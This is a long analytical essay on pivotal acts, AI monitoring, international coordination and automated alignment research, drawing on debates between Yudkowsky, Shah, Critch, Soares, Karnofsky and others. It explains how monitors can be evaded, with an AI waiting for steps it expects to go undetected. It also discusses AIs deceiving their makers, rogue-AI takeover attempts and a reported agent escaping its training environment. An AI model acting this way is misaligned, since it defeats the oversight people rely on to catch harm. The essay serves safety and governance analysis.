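Finally, a program could check for unusual activations, the numbers that a network computes as it works. Suppose one of them stayed between −2 and 3 throughout training. If it reaches 7 during the real task, the program stops everything. This check suits the operator because it uses the AI's internals without requiring anyone to know what they mean. However, harmless work may set it off, because designing a human scanner is a new task, and it could miss a harmful plan that produces only ordinary activations.

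Yudkowsky calls these shallow ideas and says he can produce any number of them. He doesn't usually write them up, because he doesn't believe they can save the world. But he doesn't argue in the list itself that they would do nothing, so an operator with nothing better should presumably use all four.

### What monitoring can buy

A calculation with invented numbers shows why careful monitoring looks so promising. Suppose the real task takes 1,000 steps, and the AI has a 0.1% chance of attempting something harmful at each step. With no monitor, the chance of finishing without harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

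If an AI has a 0.001 chance of attempting harm at each of a task's 1,000 steps, a monitor that blocks 99% of harmful attempts reduces the chance that harm gets through at any one step to 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The chance that none gets through in the whole task is then (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. With a monitor that blocks only half of the attempts, it is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. So an AI that is fairly likely to try something terrible can still be fairly safe to use if the monitor is good.

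The monitor will also raise false alarms. If it does so on 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The figure of 99% assumes that the operator looks into each alarm and carries on from the same step. If the operator instead discards the attempt and starts again until a run finishes with no alarm, each new attempt gives the monitor another chance to miss something harmful. Only about 14% of attempts would finish cleanly, and the chance that harm goes undetected before one does rises from 1% to about 3%. With the monitor that catches half, that chance rises from 39% to 62%.

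Halting also takes time, and a halt is only useful if somebody can fix what caused it. In a scenario Yudkowsky described to Shah, an AI company sees its system begin to manipulate people, which causes an enormous fuss. The staff recognize the warning sign, but they only know how to make it go away, not how to fix the underlying problem. Meanwhile, it keeps getting easier for others to build AGI. An operator with a lead of eleven weeks could use it up after only a few such halts.

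A much bigger weakness in the arithmetic is that multiplying the chances together assumes the AI's errors are independent of the monitor's, so that the AI is no more likely to attempt harm when the monitor will miss it. That is reasonable for an AI that makes mistakes at random, but not for one that waits until it expects to go undetected.

Suppose the monitor catches 99% of blunders because it works perfectly at most steps but fails at a random 1% of them. The blundering AI still has a 99% chance of a harmless run. But an AI that wants to do harm, and can recognise when the monitor is failing, will wait for such a step. The chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. The monitor is therefore nearly worthless against this AI, even though its score in tests against random blunders is still 99%.

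The operator can counter this by keeping the AI from learning where the blind steps are, for example by having different reviewers check randomly chosen steps. If the AI can't tell, a single deliberate attempt goes undetected only 1% of the time, and the first failure exposes the AI. This would be a real gain, and probably the best use of an operator's caution. But it depends on the AI being unable to work out what its makers are trying to hide, which becomes harder to count on as the AI gets smarter.

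### Possible is not the same as wise

Shah is unsure whether training on people's judgements in weak-safe settings is safe, and his uncertainty fits all this better than confidence in either direction. When Yudkowsky described such training as something Shah wanted to do, Shah said that was too strong, and that it was closer to a scenario he couldn't prove was unsafe but didn't strongly believe was safe.

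He has several reasons for not assuming that an AI capable of a pivotal act would be deadly. Many partial measures raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, and he thinks it reasonably likely that they raise it above the level needed for a pivotal act. A capable AI will also have learned human concepts before reinforcement learning begins, so he wouldn't be shocked if the training attached its motives to the right concepts.

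Yudkowsky objects that a pivotal act is completely unlike the weak-safe tasks, and he expects the AI's ability to carry over to it but not its corrigibility. Shah replies that knowing the AI's use differs from its training isn't enough to predict what will carry over. In Yudkowsky's own example of the red and blue cars, the training did carry over.

Shah accepts that the first uncontrollable superintelligence has to be right the first time. He mostly rejects a further claim, often conflated with the first, that people can learn almost nothing about it from experiments on weaker systems they can control. If he is right, the worm and the mouse provide some evidence about the superintelligence.

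These arguments don't make the plan a good one, and Shah doesn't claim they do. In a later exchange about the version with two debating AIs, he thought a 50% chance of disaster was plausible and put his own estimate at perhaps 30%, which he called very unstable. He added that if humanity survived this way, it would have disgraced itself by taking the risk.

Whether a 30% risk is acceptable depends on what happens if the operator waits. Suppose, as in the invented figures from earlier, that each rival project has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. With three rivals, the chance of disaster during a year's delay is about 6%. The delay is worth it if the extra work reduces the operator's own risk from 30% to below about 26%, which seems achievable in a year. With fifty rivals, the chance of disaster during the delay is 64%, so waiting would be a mistake even if it made the operator's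 AI perfectly safe.

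## The case against any single actor planning a pivotal act

These sums about waiting assume that each rival has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, whatever the careful operator is planning. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this kind of reasoning leaves out a large harm, because other people find out what an institution intends and react long before it can do anything. If three rivals expected an attack and cut enough corners to double their yearly risk, the chance that at least one of them would cause a disaster within a year would rise from 6% to 11.5%. This might happen before the operator had trained anything.

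### Harm before the act

In *Pivotal act intentions* (April 2022), Critch asks readers to imagine running an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His definition of force includes violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might wipe competitors' data, send out tiny robots that destroy AI hardware without directly hurting anyone, or generate media campaigns that get competitors legally shut down. Or it might only demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to stop "or else".

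An institution planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with them. Within the institution, the feeling of "us against the world" weakens as the team grows and people leave for other jobs. A new employee who questions the plan may look like an outsider, and colleagues start to wonder who will defect. In a later essay, Critch adds that the chief executive would worry that staff willing to attack other companies might walk out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against their own employer.

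If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. That pressure would make it harder for the operator to halt at every anomaly, as the thought experiment requires. People recruited for their willingness to destroy other people's chips may also be the wrong people to trust with that job.

Staff who leave also tell rival companies that somebody is prepared to attack their hardware. The rivals may fear being hurt if such an attack goes wrong, which would give them a strong reason to get to AGI first.

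One commenter doubted that fear of attack would add much to the pressure to race, because companies already have more than enough reasons to do so. But a company that could accept coming second in a race for profit couldn't accept it if it expected the winner to destroy its computers.

### The step that doesn't follow

Critch had heard dozens of people argue for forcible shutdown, and at least a dozen of those he met were serious. He agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he doesn't think the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, since others can act too. A company will probably develop surprising AI capabilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible,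 and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

He accepts destroying hardware in an emergency, and thinks humanity should have tools for quickly shutting down an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or that an irresponsible country is building. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to make such tools. One reason is that an AGI that prescribes an attack on other people's property may be deceiving its makers, and an operator who doesn't understand the AI would struggle to rule that out.

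### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch proposed an alternative called a pivotal process, a decisive improvement that many people and institutions bring about together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch doesn't predict that the second way will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

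Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the pulse devices and decide what to do about countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such measures are.

A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems argued that pulse devices of this kind probably need an explosive charge, so a false alarm would amount to firing a missile, perhaps into another country. The commenter then sketched a monitoring network that would be hard to hack. Separate machines would inspect internet traffic and could send a central computer nothing but alerts in a fixed format, and a machine that went silent would be noticed. Nobody could specify how to build the detector, since it is unclear what a rogue AI looks like in network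 traffic.

Another participant explained that an imprecise detector either shuts down nearly everything or lets a rogue AI through, depending on how readily it fires. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to recognise AIs more advanced than any its designers had seen. If people keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the updates.

All this would be just as true if a single company built the system, so it is an objection to the immune system, which Critch offered only as a placeholder, and not to sharing the work among many institutions. But it leaves his proposal without a worked example. Yudkowsky's side has the same problem, because he doesn't recommend his own public example.

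### Which is less unlikely

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the most important reply to Critch's first essay. He objected that Critch had listed the problems with planning a unilateral act without comparing them to the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together effectively. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how other people would react.

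His evidence was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. People know what a plague looks like, scientists have demonstrated the danger, and there are many ideas for regulating the research. No giant industry depends on it. Yet the world had not banned it, and AI is a harder case in nearly every respect. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

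Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intention to carry it out. He argued that nobody can carry out an invasive act without preparation, and that a project preparing for one will spread fear and panic. He conceded to Yudkowsky that, as an observer outside the universe, he might take the same side of the bet, but he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. He also expected them to become easier to persuade, because as the technology gets scarier, it takes less imagination to see the danger.

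One formula can hold both men's points. Let *q* be the chance that coordination succeeds if nobody plans an attack. Assume that a project planning one halves that chance, and that its act works 5% of the time when coordination fails. The overall chance of success with the plan is then

*q*/2 + (1 − *q*/2) × 0.05

If *q* is 20%, the plan lowers the chance of success to 14.5%. If *q* is 1%, the plan raises it to about 5.5%. The two options are equally good when *q* is about 9.5%. These values are invented, but with any similar ones, Wentworth can be right about what to do even if Critch is entirely right about the harm, provided that coordination is unlikely enough to succeed.

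A year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment. There was still no ban on AI capabilities research, and he didn't expect one, but governments had moved slightly closer to stopping it than he had thought they would.

His estimate also assumes that the act would be enough on its own. Another commenter asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government on Earth would consider the team an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world than before. The AI would therefore have to be able to defeat every army, and its owners would probably have to become a world government or control the existing ones. Someone suggested durable nanomachines that would keep destroying GPUs, but the commenter replied that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. The need to run the world afterwards is a serious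 difficulty for the original argument, because a pivotal act was supposed to require an AI that is easier to align than one that runs the world.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defends keeping such acts under discussion. He distinguishes a plan unlikely to *cause* a disaster from one unlikely to be *followed* by a disaster. His example is the American regulators who held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They prevented whatever harm the tests might have done, but far more harm followed because people went untested. Similarly, every extra institution that has to agree slows down a careful AI project, and a careless one may finish first.

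Bensinger welcomed work on pivotal processes, but he thought that if the future is saved, there is only a 2–5% chance that such a process will be how. A critic in the same thread had given about the same odds to planned pivotal acts. Bensinger argued that even someone who sees a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be needed shouldn't want discussion of it to be stigmatized, because people who have never discussed such an act will do it badly if they have to act in a hurry. That is a good reason to study pivotal acts in public, but not much of a reason for a company to adopt one as its plan, which is what Critch mainly objects to.

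Another commenter suggested a compromise: nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should carry it out. The commenter didn't expect this norm to speed up the race, since good people would be equally happy for another good person to do it. But rivals would have to believe this about each other, and the leaders of AI companies often founded them because they didn't trust the others.

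### Heroism and layers

The commenter who compared AI safety with nuclear power plant safety thinks the concept of a pivotal act also distorts people's search for ideas. People looking for one ask themselves for something enormous, so they come up with nanobots rather than a programme that gets another fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously each year.

He accepts that heroics can work. A SWAT team that burst into the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly would have prevented the disaster. But he doesn't think most of a plant's safety comes from such rescues. For AI, he would look for steady pressures in the right direction, such as profit, engineering culture and useful theory. He expects developers to want some alignment because aligned systems often perform better, although he doesn't claim that this would be enough.

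Many small measures can greatly reduce risk even if none of them looks pivotal alone. Twenty measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would reduce a 50% risk to 50% × 0.9²⁰, or about 6%. This calculation holds only if each measure works whether or not the others have failed. A sufficiently capable AI, unlike a reactor, might search for a way past all the measures at once.

Bensinger objected that a general rule about complex systems gives no warning when a particular system is the exception, and "you just die if you over-rely on the heuristic". He expects an exception because he thinks of AGI as an invention that suddenly starts to work, leaving the world little time for gradual improvement. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually has much less reason to give up on layers.

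### What rival states would do

The frightened rivals in Critch's essays are mostly companies, but states have more ways to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if any state tried to dominate the world with AI, other states would sabotage the project before it was finished. The project would endanger every country if it lost control of its AI and have every other country at its mercy if it didn't, so a rival government has good reason to stop it without knowing which will happen. A promise to hand the big decisions back to humanity afterwards, like the one Soares has in mind, would do little to change that.

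Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then recruit insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. As a precedent, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

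Interference by other governments would hurt a careful operator more than a careless one, because each trial, from the worm to the donated human brain, gives them more time to find out and intervene. A foreign agency could also covertly sabotage the project by altering the training data. The AI might then acquire different preferences, and the operator would have no way to look for them in its internals.

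Other governments would have reason to be alarmed even by a well-meant attempt. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that anything above a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Shah's rough estimate of the risk from a pivotal act with two debating AIs is 30%, a hundred thousand times Compton's limit.

Deterrence only works if rivals notice a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a giant government compound in the desert, which would be hard to miss. But rivals might well overlook a company that reached a dangerous ability in what looked like an ordinary training run, and bombing its data centre afterwards would achieve little if copies of the AI were already elsewhere. Governments could also misjudge a harmless project and start a war over it. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, remote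 sites for data centres and off-switches that several states control jointly. Those switches closely resemble the emergency tools that Critch wanted humanity to have.

To substitute for a pivotal act, the standoff would have to hold every time somebody came close to superintelligence, until people knew how to build it safely. It would also need strict control of chips and model weights to stop terrorists and other small groups that threats don't deter. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a period in which states have an incentive to become more open with each other.

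### A treaty instead of an act

In 2017, MIRI wanted a project to build a limited AGI and use it to end the acute risk period, but by November 2025 its governance team wanted governments to stop anyone from building such a system until it was safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Soares and Bensinger commented on the draft.

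The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. They would forbid anyone to keep, outside a monitored site, more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

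The number sixteen reflects how slowly a group hiding that many chips could break the rules. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, sixteen chips take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, the same chips could match today's two-year run in under four weeks.

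This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general AI, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could monitor this research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed voluntary pauses because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The draft treaty treats verification as a serious problem, and it doesn't rely on goodwill to restrain armies. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their AI projects. The treaty therefore keeps the force that made pivotal acts so alarming, but states would use it under published rules instead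 of a company using it in secret. This answers much of Critch's objection but not all of Yudkowsky's questions about who controls that force.

The treaty would be pivotal in Yudkowsky's original sense if it held for long enough, which would require nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. People would also have to use the time well, since the restrictions would end only after alignment researchers had built up a record of success over years. Above all, the treaty would need political will, which Scher and colleagues say doesn't yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

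### Limits agreed between companies

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, which no leading developer had done before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's summary of their statement. Critch had predicted that frightening AI abilities would win over outsiders. These abilities seem to have won over many insiders too, though so far this has mostly led to requests.

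In OpenAI's more specific proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage of pausing as real, a problem that shared limits are supposed to solve.

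OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below.

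Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that this measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on the measure, and thinks a complete scheme would need to make up for them. A company that had reached such a limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could still make its models more capable. Unfortunately, this would encourage the same kind of training that leaves the operator in the thought experiment ignorant of the AI's preferences.

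Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right if the companies decide when a limit may move, but too harsh if somebody else does. Anthropic has offered part of an answer on checking. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk staff.

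Individual companies are also slowing down a little on their own. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). These delays may help Anthropic secure and align its own models, but they don't stop anyone else.

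Agreed limits would have the same weakness if only the leading American companies accepted them. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. To replace a pivotal act, the limits would have to bind those developers too, count what reinforcement learning adds, and be enforced through inspections and penalties. Such limits would closely resemble MIRI's treaty, but with a higher ceiling.

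## Is any task both safe to train for and large enough to matter?

If an AI too weak to hurt anyone could perform a task that ended the acute risk period, nobody would need a treaty or an attack on rival projects. People have looked for such a task for years. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says they haven't found one because "nothing like that exists".

### Strong enough to help, strong enough to kill

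A pivotal act has to stop other AI developers, who will resist and are about as clever as the people trying to stop them. The AI therefore has to find a plan that people couldn't, and the plan has to work despite opposition from the whole world. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to do this could also kill everyone. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively keeps it stable.

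It helps to put ability on a single scale. Let *H* be what people can already do, *P* the ability that the easiest pivotal act requires, and *D* the ability at which a badly aimed AI becomes deadly. A weak pivotal act exists only if

*H* < *P* < *D*

Many impressive abilities lie between *H* and *D*. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, but neither achievement stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky claims that nothing in that range does. He supports this with a general reason and a long, unsuccessful search for a counterexample, but he hasn't proved it. Ability also isn't really a single scale, and people looking for a weak pivotal act usually hope for an AI that is brilliant at one thing and poor at the things that would make it deadly.

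An act could also be "weak" in that it is easy to train for. If an AI could practise the task safely and cheaply millions of times, its makers could reward the good attempts and wouldn't have to trust it in a new situation. *AGI Ruin* says that no such act is known. An AI couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the world's GPUs, for example, because other people would notice the first one. *AGI Ruin* also says that there is no pivotal plan that people could fully check before using it.

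Yudkowsky uses GPU burning only as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would need to be. He calls it a mild overestimate, and points out that if it were exactly right, it would be the smallest sufficient task and he would have to recommend it. He mainly uses it to test proposals, by asking how a given alignment method would work on a system that could shut down every GPU, and finds that many methods suit only systems too weak to do so. But if GPU burning is an overestimate, a less powerful system would be enough, and the disagreement is largely about how much less powerful it could be.

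### Four candidates

| Task | What the AI must be able to do | What people could check first | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the world's AI chips | Find and destroy hardware everywhere, against resistance | Single devices in a sealed test, but not their spread through the world | Until people rebuild, or learn to do more with fewer chips |
| Upload fifty researchers | Design molecular machinery and a brain scanner | Scans of animals, then whether an upload resembles the original person | As long as the uploads keep their judgement and rivals stay behind |
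| Defend the world against rogue AI | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them | Each defence separately, against attacks that people can stage | As long as the defenders keep up |
| Automate alignment research | Disputed: anything from running experiments to inventing new theories | Measurable results fairly well, large conclusions poorly | Permanently, if the solution is right and everyone uses it |

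The easiest way to disable chips would be a computer virus that breaks graphics cards. It would need a different flaw for each manufacturer's cards, and companies could replace broken cards with spares that had never been plugged in. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had a single target whose layout its makers knew, and it probably still took two governments to build. Today's AI systems are much better at hacking, but they can't hack an unplugged card, so people who discuss this task end up imagining tiny machines.

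Even complete success might not last. Suppose an attack destroyed 90% of the chips and nobody replaced them. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate given in the draft treaty, they would make up for the loss in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). If the attack destroyed 99%, this would take about 4.2 years. Researchers with fewer chips would probably make slower progress, which would lengthen the delay, but new chip factories would shorten it.

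Permanently stopping every rival may not give the group that did it much time either, because some of the pressure to hurry would not come from rivals. The group would hold the only powerful AI in the world. Its allies would want results, the government that authorised the act might lose an election, and people would be dying of diseases that a stronger AI could cure. The group might then rush to build a superintelligence and choose its goal badly, perhaps using a formula for combining everyone's wishes that has a flaw obvious only in hindsight. Stopping rivals would not prevent that mistake. The act could still be pivotal if it greatly improved the odds of a good outcome, but people would need to have done much of the thinking about goals beforehand.

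A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for keeping any other AI from taking control for the foreseeable future. The second may be much easier, but it leaves the group that carries it out with a deadline.

Uploading people would let them think faster, so even a lead of a few weeks would give them enough time. But it requires molecular machinery, which puts it well inside the range of tasks Yudkowsky considers deadly. An upload would also be hard to check. Friends could compare it with the original person, but a slight fault in judgement might appear only after centuries of the upload's own time, which would pass before anyone outside had finished reading the notes from the first month.

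Of the candidate tasks, defending against out-of-control AGIs looks least like an attack. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, discusses it in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* The case for defence depends heavily on whether attacking is easier than defending. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that the usual nanotechnology story supports a pre-emptive strike only because it assumes nobody could defend against the nanomachines. If defences were as easy to build as the nanomachines, building them would make at least as much sense as striking first.

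Defenders might also get practice against rogue AIs. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, the first ones could be beatable, because an AI might attempt a takeover despite poor odds if it expects its makers to delete it or if it overestimates its own strength.

A defender has to protect everything that matters. If 200 essential systems each have a 99% chance of withstanding a determined attacker, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The odds are better if people can recover from a single breach, but the number of attackers may also keep growing. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world where alignment works but nobody carries out a pivotal act, and expects more and more AIs that can improve themselves. Defence would then have to continue indefinitely, and a weak AI seems unlikely to manage that alone.

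### What "helping with alignment research" could mean

Automating alignment research has more supporters than any other candidate task, and AI companies are already working on it. When Shah said he wished the earlier debate had dealt with it properly, Yudkowsky asked him what a safely narrow AI would do to help.

Shah gave three examples. An AI assistant could inspect a neural network and label its parts in terms people understand. It could go further and rewrite the whole network as a readable program. Or it could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, so researchers could train the behaviour away or use the inputs as a test.

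Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean very different things. An AI could be clever enough to give us the textbook from the future, which would be pivotal but deadly if the AI were misaligned. It could help with literature reviews, which is safe but changes nothing. Or it could help with what Shah had described, which Yudkowsky called clever tricks for translating a network's numbers into human language. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try such tricks, but never thought they would be enough. Shah replied that he meant this third kind of help.

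Yudkowsky objected to them because a better view inside an AI might show it was planning to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to make it stop. Shah replied that his third example does change the AI. He also noticed that making the proposal concrete hadn't settled anything, since they still disagreed about how hard it is to align a network nobody understands.

When somebody proposes a weak use of AGI, Yudkowsky likes to ask why people don't start on it now using humans. If literature reviews could save the world, he told Shah, it would be worth spending $50 million on them today. This is a good test for proposals that wouldn't help at any scale, but it is less good for work that would help if there were enormously more of it, because AI makes that work cheaper.

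### Where Karnofsky and Soares part

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares and Karnofsky debate whether an AI could do important alignment research before becoming dangerous. Their test case is a scaled-up text predictor that is then trained with a little reinforcement learning to imitate a researcher called Alice. Soares thinks the trouble begins well before the reinforcement learning.

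Karnofsky pictures the model as many small predictors, each of which gains influence when it helps guess the next word correctly. At first the successful ones capture trivia, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. Once the model has learned all the trivia, it can improve further only by predicting what Alice does after she has decoded every neuron in a network and must work out how they fit together.

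Soares thinks the training then goes one of two ways. It may give more influence to predictors that step back from the task, identify its purpose, gather options and remove obstacles. These predictors succeed because Alice does the same things, and they would be just as useful for almost any other goal. Otherwise, the model is safe but not useful, because it wanders without making progress. For example, it decodes the first neuron again or writes at length about what Alice has achieved so far.

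The model that doesn't amble will also have learned something about decency, but Soares expects this to be much less robust than its habits of pursuing goals. If those habits are slightly wrong, the model gets nowhere and corrects them, but nothing similar corrects a slight error in what it refuses to do. Original research also involves reflection, and a researcher who keeps asking what a project is for may end up with a different purpose. Soares has in mind an AI that develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as people do, rather than one that rewrites its own code. The AI would have learned decency in terms of its old concepts.

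Karnofsky disagrees with Soares on two points. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid egregiously awful actions, since that is a modest goal. He also thinks alignment research may be a narrower skill than Soares supposes, so an AI could do it excellently while being stupid in many ways and not reflective enough to change its own aims. He says this second disagreement may matter more, because if good research did require that much reflection, he would find it much less plausible that training could make an AI reliably avoid awful actions.

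A commenter who later reviewed the debate thought neither man had a decisive case but found Karnofsky's side more worrying. Some real people would build world-conquering machines under some circumstances, so a perfect imitation of a person isn't automatically safe, and an imperfect one may have the person's abilities without their values. The reviewer doubted that an imitation could be good enough to be useful yet poor enough to be harmless. Yudkowsky has the same doubt about weak pivotal acts in general.

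Karnofsky proposed evidence that should change Soares's mind: an AI trained roughly as companies trained them in early 2023, and still silly in important respects, would be the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper. He listed a dozen or so examples and set the bar near the bottom of the list, but the work had to grapple with the problem rather than rely on "a weird trick". Soares agreed that a clear signal was possible, but was less hopeful of getting one because people had so often been excited by alignment work that he considered hopeless.

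### What AI researchers did in 2026

The closest thing to such a test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and shared its score with the others. The teams worked for up to 48 hours.

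The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark,

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on one benchmark has closed half of the gap to 1. If it also rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on a second benchmark, it has closed a fifth of the gap there. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the model had not improved on the second benchmark, the overall score would have been zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing only the easy part.

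The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks they had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on these the agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of about 150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

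In a further experiment, a weaker AI helped to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, and within about 60 hours it found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. Opus 4.8 is two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the current pace.

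An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Yudkowsky's $50 million would therefore buy about 170 years of full-time work from people, or more than 6,000 from agents, not counting the cost of experiments. He once told Shah that if someone could test 60 of his ideas for seeing inside AI systems, perhaps three would work. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but for a different and easier kind of problem.

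The agents mostly applied known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on improved versions of its own answers, an approach based on published work. They could be more original when Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel. The resulting method did much better than the usual one on open-ended tests for power seeking, but worse on those for sycophancy. Soares had already allowed that a shallow imitator might analyse a thousand neurons the way people had analysed ten. Most of the agents' work looks like a very good version of that, so it falls short of what Karnofsky asked for.

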